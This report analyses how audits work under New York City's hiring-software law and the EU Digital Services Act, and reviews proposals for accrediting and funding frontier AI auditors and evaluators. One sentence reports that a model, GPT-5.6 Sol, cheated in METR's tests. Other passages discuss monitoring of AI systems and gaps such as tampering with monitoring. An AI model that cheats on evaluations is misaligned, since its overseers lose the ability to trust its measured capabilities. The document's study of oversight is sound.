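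The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only for employers the city catches. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement should lead to more audits, but it won't make them more thorough, because the Comptroller's review covered how the city polices employers, and the loose definition of an auditor remains.

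### Stricter rules for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes it much easier to notice a missing audit. The European Commission decides which online platforms and search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and publishes the list, and each listed service must be audited at least once a year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) could therefore identify Temu and the pornography site XNXX as having published no report by December 2025.

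Article 37 of the Act also sets out in some detail who may do the work.

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides whether a company needs an audit | The employer | The European Commission |
| Expertise | No requirement | Proven expertise in risk management, and technical competence |
| Other work for the client | Auditor can't have helped use, develop or distribute the software | No related services for 12 months before or after the audit |
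| Fee that depends on the result | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Years with the same client | No limit | Ten in a row |
| Official approval of the auditor | None | None |

The ban on other services covers only work related to the matters under audit. An accounting firm that advises a platform on its child-safety controls can't audit them that year, but one that advises the same platform on tax probably can.

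The Commission supplemented the Act with more detailed rules, called a delegated regulation. The platform itself must verify its auditor's capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. If several organisations do an audit together, each must be independent, but they can pool their expertise, according to Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026).

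Auditors have to reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. They give an opinion on the platform's compliance with each duty, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under a draft of the regulation, described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors would consider how likely a service was to break a rule, how likely its own controls were to miss the breach, and how likely they were to miss it themselves. But the regulation lets auditors choose their criteria, partly based on benchmarks the platform supplies.

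### Three accounting firms do most of the work

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the world's four largest accounting firms, wrote 17 of them.

| Auditor | Reports | Services |
|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | Apple's App Store, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Snapchat, YouTube, and Google's Search, Maps, Play and Shopping |
| Deloitte | 4 | Bing, Booking.com, LinkedIn, Zalando |
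| KPMG | 3 | AliExpress, Amazon, TikTok |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | X |
| Holistic AI | 1 | Wikipedia |

Only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round, published in late 2025, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). That left the three accounting firms with at least 16 of the original 19 services. Some third-round reports were still missing on 1 December 2026, so a full count for this year isn't possible yet.

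Zornetta argues that the expertise test and the independence rules together leave few eligible auditors. Many of the accounting firms had already done business with the platforms, and Zornetta questions whether they knew enough about content moderation, which has little in common with financial accounts. The expertise test didn't stop platforms from choosing these firms. Auditors show that they meet the test by attaching documents to their own reports, as in the appendix to the audit report for Google's Play store (Google, 2025).

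### No opinion where the Commission is investigating

The Act's most important duties, in Articles 34 and 35, require platforms to assess the "systemic" risks of their services, such as harm to children or the spread of illegal content, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In the first round, auditors declined to give an opinion on these duties for four of the 19 services, all of which the Commission was investigating: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

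The auditors said the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this approach. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

For Facebook alone, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that allows this. EY also couldn't blame Facebook's owner, Meta, for withholding evidence, because EY stated in its report that Meta had cooperated fully.

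FTI Consulting, by contrast, gave opinions on X's risk assessment even though the Commission was investigating it, and some were negative. But FTI also concluded that X was giving researchers proper access to public data, after the Commission had accused X of failing to do so. The other auditors were therefore right that they might contradict the regulator. That is a poor reason to stay silent, since an independent opinion that always agreed with the Commission would add very little.

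The practice continued in the second round. According to KPMG's figures, auditors reached no conclusion on risk assessment for 18% of services and no conclusion on measures to reduce the risks for 17%. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram. The Commission has not formally objected, according to Albert.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also said the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments. Meta can still contest these findings. An auditor with access to the company's staff and data might have raised the problem two years earlier, but EY had declined to judge that part of Meta's compliance.

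### X replaces a critical auditor

FTI's report on X was the only one in the first round with negative opinions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks it had to assess. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its data practices but couldn't produce it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. FTI objected that X counted this policy only as a safeguard, although it could also create risks.

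X refused to carry out the recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group. BDO followed the group's advice to give no conclusion on matters under investigation. KPMG found that BDO's report gave no negative opinion on any individual duty, though BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations.

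Article 37 limits how long a company can keep the same auditor, but it doesn't prevent the company from dismissing an auditor after a single critical report. X's auditor would have been better protected if X had needed the Commission's consent to replace it.

Platforms don't always replace a critical auditor. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that checking every user's age would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks across its site. FTI provided real scrutiny, but only the Commission can force Pornhub to act on it.

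### What the auditors did and didn't test

Auditors often avoided deciding what the law required. Under its contract with Meta, EY would give no "opinions of legal interpretation", and Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY had challenged Meta's reading of the Act. EY mostly copied the text of each duty and added Meta's definitions of words such as "promptly".

This can hide a violation. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer recommendations that aren't based on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that when Facebook and Instagram users chose this option, the choice didn't last. EY didn't mention the problem. Holznagel thinks this is probably because EY never worked out how effective the option had to be.

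The tests were also cautious. For example, EY looked at a report of illegal content submitted through Facebook's form and confirmed that Facebook had sent an automatic receipt. Holznagel saw no sign that auditors had sent platforms large numbers of reports to measure the platforms' responses, or had tried to get around their safeguards. In its report on YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. Yet algorithms that recommend content are among the main sources of the risks the Act is meant to control.

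Auditors mostly checked procedures when reviewing the risk duties. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. Albert found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but didn't say whether any feature had already required one.

Results are also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* looked at how auditors of eight platforms handled a rule on labelling influencers' advertisements. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the rule differently and tested compliance with varying rigour.

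The audits did better on specific duties. Zornetta found that in the first round, auditors identified material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency reports. These reports cover matters like how many posts a platform removed and how many people moderate its content, and outsiders previously had no good way to check them. Few auditors, though, systematically compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

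Some audits also revealed rules that platforms had not made public. The Facebook report showed that Meta considers an answer to a user's complaint timely if it comes within 72 hours. It also showed that a user can break the rules on illegal content seven times in a year before Facebook blocks them, and that the first block lasts only 24 hours.

A "positive" result can therefore mean different things. An auditor can check a transparency report against a platform's internal records without having a view on what makes a platform safe. Deciding whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers requires independent judgment, which most auditors avoided.

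### Are the audits getting better?

Defenders of the audits argue that the first round was mainly a baseline for later improvement. Auditors had no earlier reports to learn from, and courts and regulators had not yet settled what many of the duties meant. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) describe "measurable improvements" in compliance by the second round. All three work for KPMG, which performs some of the audits.

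The table shows KPMG's count of the opinions on individual duties.

| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the figures appear to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor replaced a negative opinion with no opinion, as BDO did on some of X's duties, the results would look better even if the platform hadn't changed. The second round also included four new services. Because the figures count auditors' opinions, better results could mean either that platforms improved or that auditors became more lenient.

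Some of the improvement is probably real. Negative opinions on the public ad archives that platforms must keep fell from about 63% to 19%, and an archive is fairly easy to check. Auditors also didn't become more lenient on everything, since negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what happened to content they reported and how to appeal. Wikipedia received no negative opinions in the first round but had the highest share of any service in the second, from the same auditor.

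Clearer standards may help auditors more than experience does. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, and Scott and Jahangir found that most platforms now compare their own procedures with them. Auditors can also check a platform's procedures against the guidelines, so they no longer have to rely on the platform's idea of what is appropriate. The guidelines aren't binding, but a platform that ignores them will have to explain why.

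Holznagel warns against treating the first audits as a model, because a cautious practice can become the accepted standard. For example, the industry group's advice began as a response to uncertainty in the first round of audits and had spread to X by the second.

The European Commission can gather evidence without relying on platforms' auditors. The Commission says it based its 2026 decision against Temu partly on a mystery shopping exercise, in which an independent testing organisation bought products on the Commission's behalf. Because the testers worked for the regulator, Temu could not replace them or limit what they bought.

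### ChatGPT joins the list

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU, and the stricter rules apply to the service from the end of December (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The law will then require OpenAI to have a yearly audit, a year before the Illinois duty begins. Google, Meta and Amazon already buy these audits for their platforms.

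The accounting firms that do audits under the Digital Services Act are learning how several frontier developers keep records and make decisions, which should help them compete for compliance audits in Illinois. But the Act doesn't require them to test models for dangerous abilities, so these audits won't train them as evaluators.

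## Proposals to accredit frontier AI auditors

Companies in New York City and under the Digital Services Act can hire auditors whom no official body has approved, and many of those auditors avoided hard questions. Several proposals for AI would make someone responsible for approving assessors, or at least specify how assessors should work. Some cover people who test models, and others cover people who review a company's procedures.

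| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who runs it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for frontier AI auditors, with four assurance levels | Models, computing hardware and company decisions | A new accreditation programme and oversight body | Proposal |
| AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations | Mostly models | Evaluators | Published; voluntary |
| California's independent verification organisations | The risks of an AI model or system | A state agency | Law signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
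| ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that certify AI management | Mostly policies, records and interviews | National accreditation bodies | Published |
| AIUC-1, for AI agents | Documents, plus tests of the agent | AIUC, a company that insures AI agents | In use |
| A new certificate from the US accountants' professional body and AIUC | AI systems and agents | Both organisations | Pilot |

If an accreditation scheme sets its standards too low, it will accredit weak auditors, and customers who would have questioned an unknown firm may not question an accredited one. If the standards are too high, few auditors will qualify, as happened with medical devices. Standards can also favor large, established firms that are good at paperwork but not at testing models.

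### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues start by grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | How long it takes | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through the customer interface, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled prompting to bring out; anything the company hides |
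| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Models without safeguards, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to every model; the right to examine any decision | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident computing records; inspections of buildings at short notice | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

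Higher levels also cover more of the company. Suppose a developer's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with hacking, but its engineers use a version without those refusals on a poorly protected network. An AAL-1 audit could assess the chatbot accurately but miss the more dangerous internal version. An AAL-2 audit might find it, and an AAL-3 auditor could examine all the company's systems.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators then had only the access that customers have, which is less than AAL-1 requires. METR's review of an early Anthropic report on sabotage risk was one of the few exceptions. Access has improved since then. The METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring could use internal systems, as an AAL-2 auditor would. But an AAL-2 audit takes months and covers the company's practices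 more broadly, so the best work in 2026 is probably still closer to AAL-1.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, mainly because the auditor must be confident that the company has left out nothing important. An employee can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would need a reliable record of how all the company's chips had been used, which is technically hard to produce. An auditor with deeper access also holds more information that thieves could steal.

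At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat. Inspectors might destroy sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need audits this strict to verify an agreement on AI safety. They guess that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments begin soon. Auditing at either level could cost several million dollars a year.

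Some of the necessary tools are improving. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding the prompts stops a developer from learning the test, but it doesn't help an auditor find a model the developer hasn't disclosed.

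The levels could make compliance in name only easier to spot. A White House signatory that bought a three-week test would have to describe it as AAL-1, and customers could see how little that covers. For now, an auditor can choose its own label, and nobody checks it.

### Accrediting auditors and checking their work

Brundage and colleagues therefore propose adding an accreditation programme with several tiers. To reach the lowest tier, people would have to show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics. They could then earn endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. Firms would qualify based on their accredited staff and their procedures for doing and checking the work.

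The endorsements would make it harder for a firm that knows only information security to pass as an expert on biological weapons. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, so a biologist wouldn't have to become an auditor before joining a team. The programme would also train academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills.

Other safety professions already put such skills in writing, as in the UK's competency framework for independent safety assessors, who review systems whose failure could kill people. A similar framework for AI might require candidates for the biosecurity endorsement to show that they had designed a test, brought out an ability that simple prompts missed and explained what the result didn't prove. This would be far more specific than the "demonstrated competence" Illinois requires. But candidates could show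 such work only if a developer had given them enough access, so a practical exam on an open model would be fairer than a framework that favours people with contacts at developers.

An "auditor of auditors" would supervise the profession, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. It would be a non-profit, so it could pay staff more than a government agency can. It would write standards, inspect audits, fine careless auditors and withdraw accreditation. A government would have the final say on its standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or the industry to control the body.

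An accreditation body could ask a second auditor to repeat a finished audit with the same access and compare the results. This would do more to expose a weak auditor than checking its certificates. But repeating a $1 million audit could cost another $1 million and occupy specialists whom other developers need, so the body would probably have to repeat only a few audits and inspect the paperwork for the rest.

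In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found that there were not yet any criteria for accrediting AI evaluators, or any institutions to do it. While policymakers work on a law, Brundage and colleagues want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for public reports on the auditors, published at least quarterly. The reports would cover, among other things, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

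The independence rules would get stricter at each level. At AAL-1, auditors would mainly disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also need to have enough other clients and to impose cooling-off periods on staff who had worked at developers. At AAL-3, somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. This suits a field with few experts, because the strictest rules would apply only where the public relies most on the result.

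The proposal relies on shared teams, in which a large professional services firm could lead an audit and pass its contractual duties on to specialist subcontractors. Making the lead auditor responsible for the whole result discourages the firms from blaming each other for mistakes, but it favours large firms, which are more likely to have the money and staff to lead.

### The evaluators' own standard

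The AI Evaluator Forum announced that it would release AEF-1, a new standard for independent evaluations, at its launch event in 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum terms for agreements between developers and evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment can't depend on the findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators choose their own measures of success and decide how to get a model to show what it can do. Reports should identify the evaluator, describe the scope, and disclose limits on access and publication.

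AEF-1 mostly concerns tests of models and does not assess the evaluator's competence. An incompetent evaluator with a fair contract could meet the standard, while an excellent one might fail because a developer refused the standard's terms. A small evaluator that needs the work may have little power to insist on them. AEF-1 is therefore more useful as a list of requirements for developers than as a credential for evaluators.

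Outsiders struggle to check whether an evaluation meets the AEF-1 standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to real evaluation projects, but contract terms were secret, so it judged access and independence from public information. The paper also found that AEF-1 fitted some projects poorly because it was designed for third-party tests of developers' systems.

Evaluators who work inside a company need further protection, such as the editorial control that the forum's later open letter demands. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes could undermine independence. It also suggests rotating evaluators so that they don't become too close to one company. But if only one or two teams can assess a particular risk, a developer may be unable to find a replacement.

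### California's official verifiers

California plans to approve assessors itself, under a law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, along with the bill that created the state's register of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), but the law sets no deadline for approving the first one. Developers in Illinois need their first auditors from 1 January 2028, so they probably can't rely on a Californian list to choose them.

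The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and explain its methods, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a reasonable market fee from a company it assesses if the amount doesn't depend on the result.

California's definition of independence is close to the one in the EU's Code of Practice, but it leaves out financial dependence. The agency must separately consider whether financial relationships affect an applicant's judgment. Even so, an organisation that gets most of its income from one developer could qualify more easily in California than under the EU's Code.

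It isn't clear whether IVOs will mainly test models or review paperwork. The law defines an AI auditor as somebody who checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and an IVO as an AI auditor with expertise in assessing an AI system's risks. But under another clause, an IVO can register without doing compliance audits. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also counted assessments under an "advanced safety standard" as audits. The agency will have to decide whether an organisation that only tests models can qualify.

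Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The bill originally gave them a strong reason to, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified models. If a certified model harmed somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law can still count as evidence in a lawsuit, but it isn't conclusive.

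Dropping it probably reduced demand, but also removed an incentive for developers to choose whichever certifier gave legal protection most cheaply, and for certifiers to compete by being lenient.

The agency could still choose poor standards for accrediting auditors. It must consult working groups that include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will have a say in who can assess them. It must also follow existing professional audit standards where practicable. This makes results easier to compare but gives an advantage to accounting firms, which already know those standards.

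The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that take account of problems such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. IVOs have to report changes in their funding and describe their methods every year. But SB 813 doesn't expressly require the agency to inspect finished assessments, so a careless IVO could keep its designation until somebody complains.

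In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, has since called for IVOs to be supported by rules on conflicts of interest, minimum standards for a complete evaluation, qualifications for both people and firms, and clearer rules on who is liable if an approved system causes harm. Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI has audited hiring software in New York, told Fathom that he would set up accreditation first because clients can't tell who is capable of the work.

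Other governments are trying versions of the same idea. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Connecticut can approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. The cap makes supervision easier, but a better newcomer may have to wait if large firms fill the places early. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed IVO every six months. This requirement would create the demand for IVOs that California lacks, but each of these developers would need two assessments a year from a small field.

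A separate federal draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would make it easier for small evaluators to enter the market, because a single lawsuit from a large developer could ruin them. But the draft would protect careless evaluators too, so the licensing body would need to inspect evaluators' work more closely.

### Certificates for management systems and AI agents

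The most developed accreditation route covers AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for developing or using AI. Companies can get a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets the requirements for the firms that issue these certificates. Schellman says it was the first firm accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, to issue them.

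These firms mostly examine paperwork. The accounting firm Sensiba points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular AI agent's safeguards work.

A firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. But a firm with nobody who can test a model could use the accreditation to win work under the White House accord from a company that wants an accredited assessment without having its models tested. If a government required the accreditation for every frontier assessment, the rule could also exclude specialist evaluators.

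AIUC-1 certification goes further because it includes tests of AI agents. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an approved firm such as Schellman gathers the audit evidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the first step is choosing which agents to assess, usually the riskiest ones if a company has several. The standard also covers matters such as plans for AI failures and safeguards against cyber misuse.

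As an insurer, AIUC has a reason to test carefully, because it could lose money when an agent it has certified fails. But it also has a reason to issue certificates, since companies won't pay for a standard that few can meet. Testing a company's customer service agent also shows little about how much the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) is developing its own certificate with AIUC. The certificate is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. That would give accountants most of a year to use it before the Illinois audits begin, but a firm that had worked only on office agents would still need people who understand catastrophic risks.

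### A small research group applies twice

Suppose a group of 15 people tests whether models help with biological weapons. It has five biologists, seven engineers, two security specialists and a manager. One developer provides 60% of its income. Two of the engineers left that developer eight months ago, and one still owns shares in it. The group has published good evaluations but has never done a compliance audit.

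The group applies to California once the state has written its criteria. It can describe its tests, and its experts are well qualified. SB 813 does not limit income from one client, so the group explains that it charges market rates and that its fees never depend on results. It promises to keep the shareholder off that developer's projects. If the agency accepts organisations that only test models and adds no stricter financial rule, the group will probably become an IVO.

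California would gain a capable evaluator, but one developer could bankrupt it by cancelling a contract. The evaluator might also use its new status to sell cybersecurity evaluations, a kind of work it has never done. Kalkar and colleagues propose to prevent such sales by having each independent verification organization (IVO) approved only for particular kinds of work.

The group then applies to the accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose. The biologists easily earn the biosecurity endorsement, but nobody in the group has studied audit methods, so several people have to train for the basic qualification. The group also has to set up formal quality management, for which a large accounting firm already has a department. If this work takes two people full time, it uses 13% of the group's staff.

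The group still couldn't lead an AAL-2 audit of its main client, because it depends on that client for most of its income. The two former employees are probably still in their cooling-off period and could only do narrow technical tasks. The group can do AAL-1 assessments, or work at AAL-2 as a subcontractor to a larger firm. The public would benefit from its biologists, but the lead firm would set the scope and write the conclusion, and it might understand much less biology.

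Some of these requirements could be lighter for a small organisation without making it less trustworthy. Kalkar and colleagues would let such an organisation show detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team. Being small doesn't justify relaxing the rule on income from one client, though, because a small organisation is less able to survive losing that client. It could find a replacement, but with so few frontier developers it might come to depend on the new client instead.

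### Paying auditors without letting developers choose them

The alternative is to change who pays. Brundage and colleagues list several possibilities, including insurers, businesses that use AI in high-risk work, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks from using AI, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. A risk that could kill thousands of people is much harder to price, and an insurer that doesn't cover it has no reason to pay for tests of it. Businesses that use AI have a similarly limited interest in testing, since most of them care about whether a model works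 reliably in their own products.

A compulsory fund would cover these risks better. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into it in advance. A separate administrator would choose the evaluator, sign the contract and pay, and neither developers nor evaluators would help govern that administrator. They compare this with the fees drug companies pay towards the US regulator's reviews of new medicines. As a warning, they cite the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another.

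The fund looks affordable. If the 96 yearly evaluations estimated earlier cost $1 million each, it would need $96 million a year, or an average of $12 million from each of the eight companies. That would be 2.4% of revenue for a developer just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, so smaller developers should pay less. Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale, along with a reserve to pay for repeat evaluations, which neither developers nor the original evaluators could block.

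A fund would help the 15-person group more than any other measure in these proposals. The group could test its main client's models without fearing for its next contract, because the client couldn't withhold that contract. It would still depend on the fund's administrator, which might prefer well-known firms because nobody would blame it for choosing them. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside grants for newcomers, but the administrator would also have to give newcomers real assignments.

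A voluntary fund would be quicker to create. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool their money in a fund started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Pooling would weaken the financial link between each developer and its evaluator, but the companies could stop contributing if they disliked the findings.

### Whether it is too early to accredit anyone

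The main argument against accrediting auditors now is that nobody knows enough about what a good audit looks like. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues and heads an evaluation company, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what "good" means for its system. Brown said there were no firm standards for what counts as enough testing. An official exam could lead people to treat a rough consensus as settled knowledge.

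Methods also change quickly. An exam written a few years ago might not have covered models that cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Brundage and colleagues admit that standards usually take years to update while AI changes within months. Developers who know exactly what an accredited auditor will check can also prepare for that and neglect other risks.

Early accreditation could also narrow the field. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that many evaluators share social networks and ideas about AI risk with developers' staff. If those evaluators wrote the first exams, they might equate competence with knowing their own methods and fail candidates who would notice problems they miss.

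These are good reasons to avoid prescribing one set of tests, but an accreditor can already check whether a firm has relevant experts, keeps proper records, protects secrets and discloses its clients. Kalkar and colleagues would start with expertise and quality management, and would require particular methods only after research had shown that they worked.

Accreditors could also grant provisional status, which Sensiba already holds as an AIUC-1 auditor. A provisional auditor of frontier models could assess a few kinds of risk for a fixed period while the accreditor monitored its work. To keep this from becoming a permanent accreditation with a lower standard, the status would have to expire, and the firm would have to include the word "provisional" wherever it advertised its status.

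Accreditors could also test what auditors find instead of dictating how they work. Forensic laboratories undergo proficiency tests, sometimes disguised as ordinary casework. An AI accreditor might give applicants a model with a hidden ability and see who discovers it. This would let applicants use new methods, but someone would have to keep preparing new models because the answers would eventually leak.

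Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, the supervisor would review some of an accredited evaluator's finished assessments at random, along with high-risk ones and any that attracted credible complaints. An evaluator that couldn't support its conclusion would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it would have to stop taking new assignments and could lose its accreditation.

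Revocation is the weakest of these safeguards while there are so few auditors. If one of only two teams accredited for biological risk did careless work, revoking its accreditation could leave several developers without an evaluator. A regulator would be tempted to overlook the problem, much as the EU kept old medical device certificates valid when it ran short of notified bodies. The threat of revocation will be more credible once other teams can take over the work.
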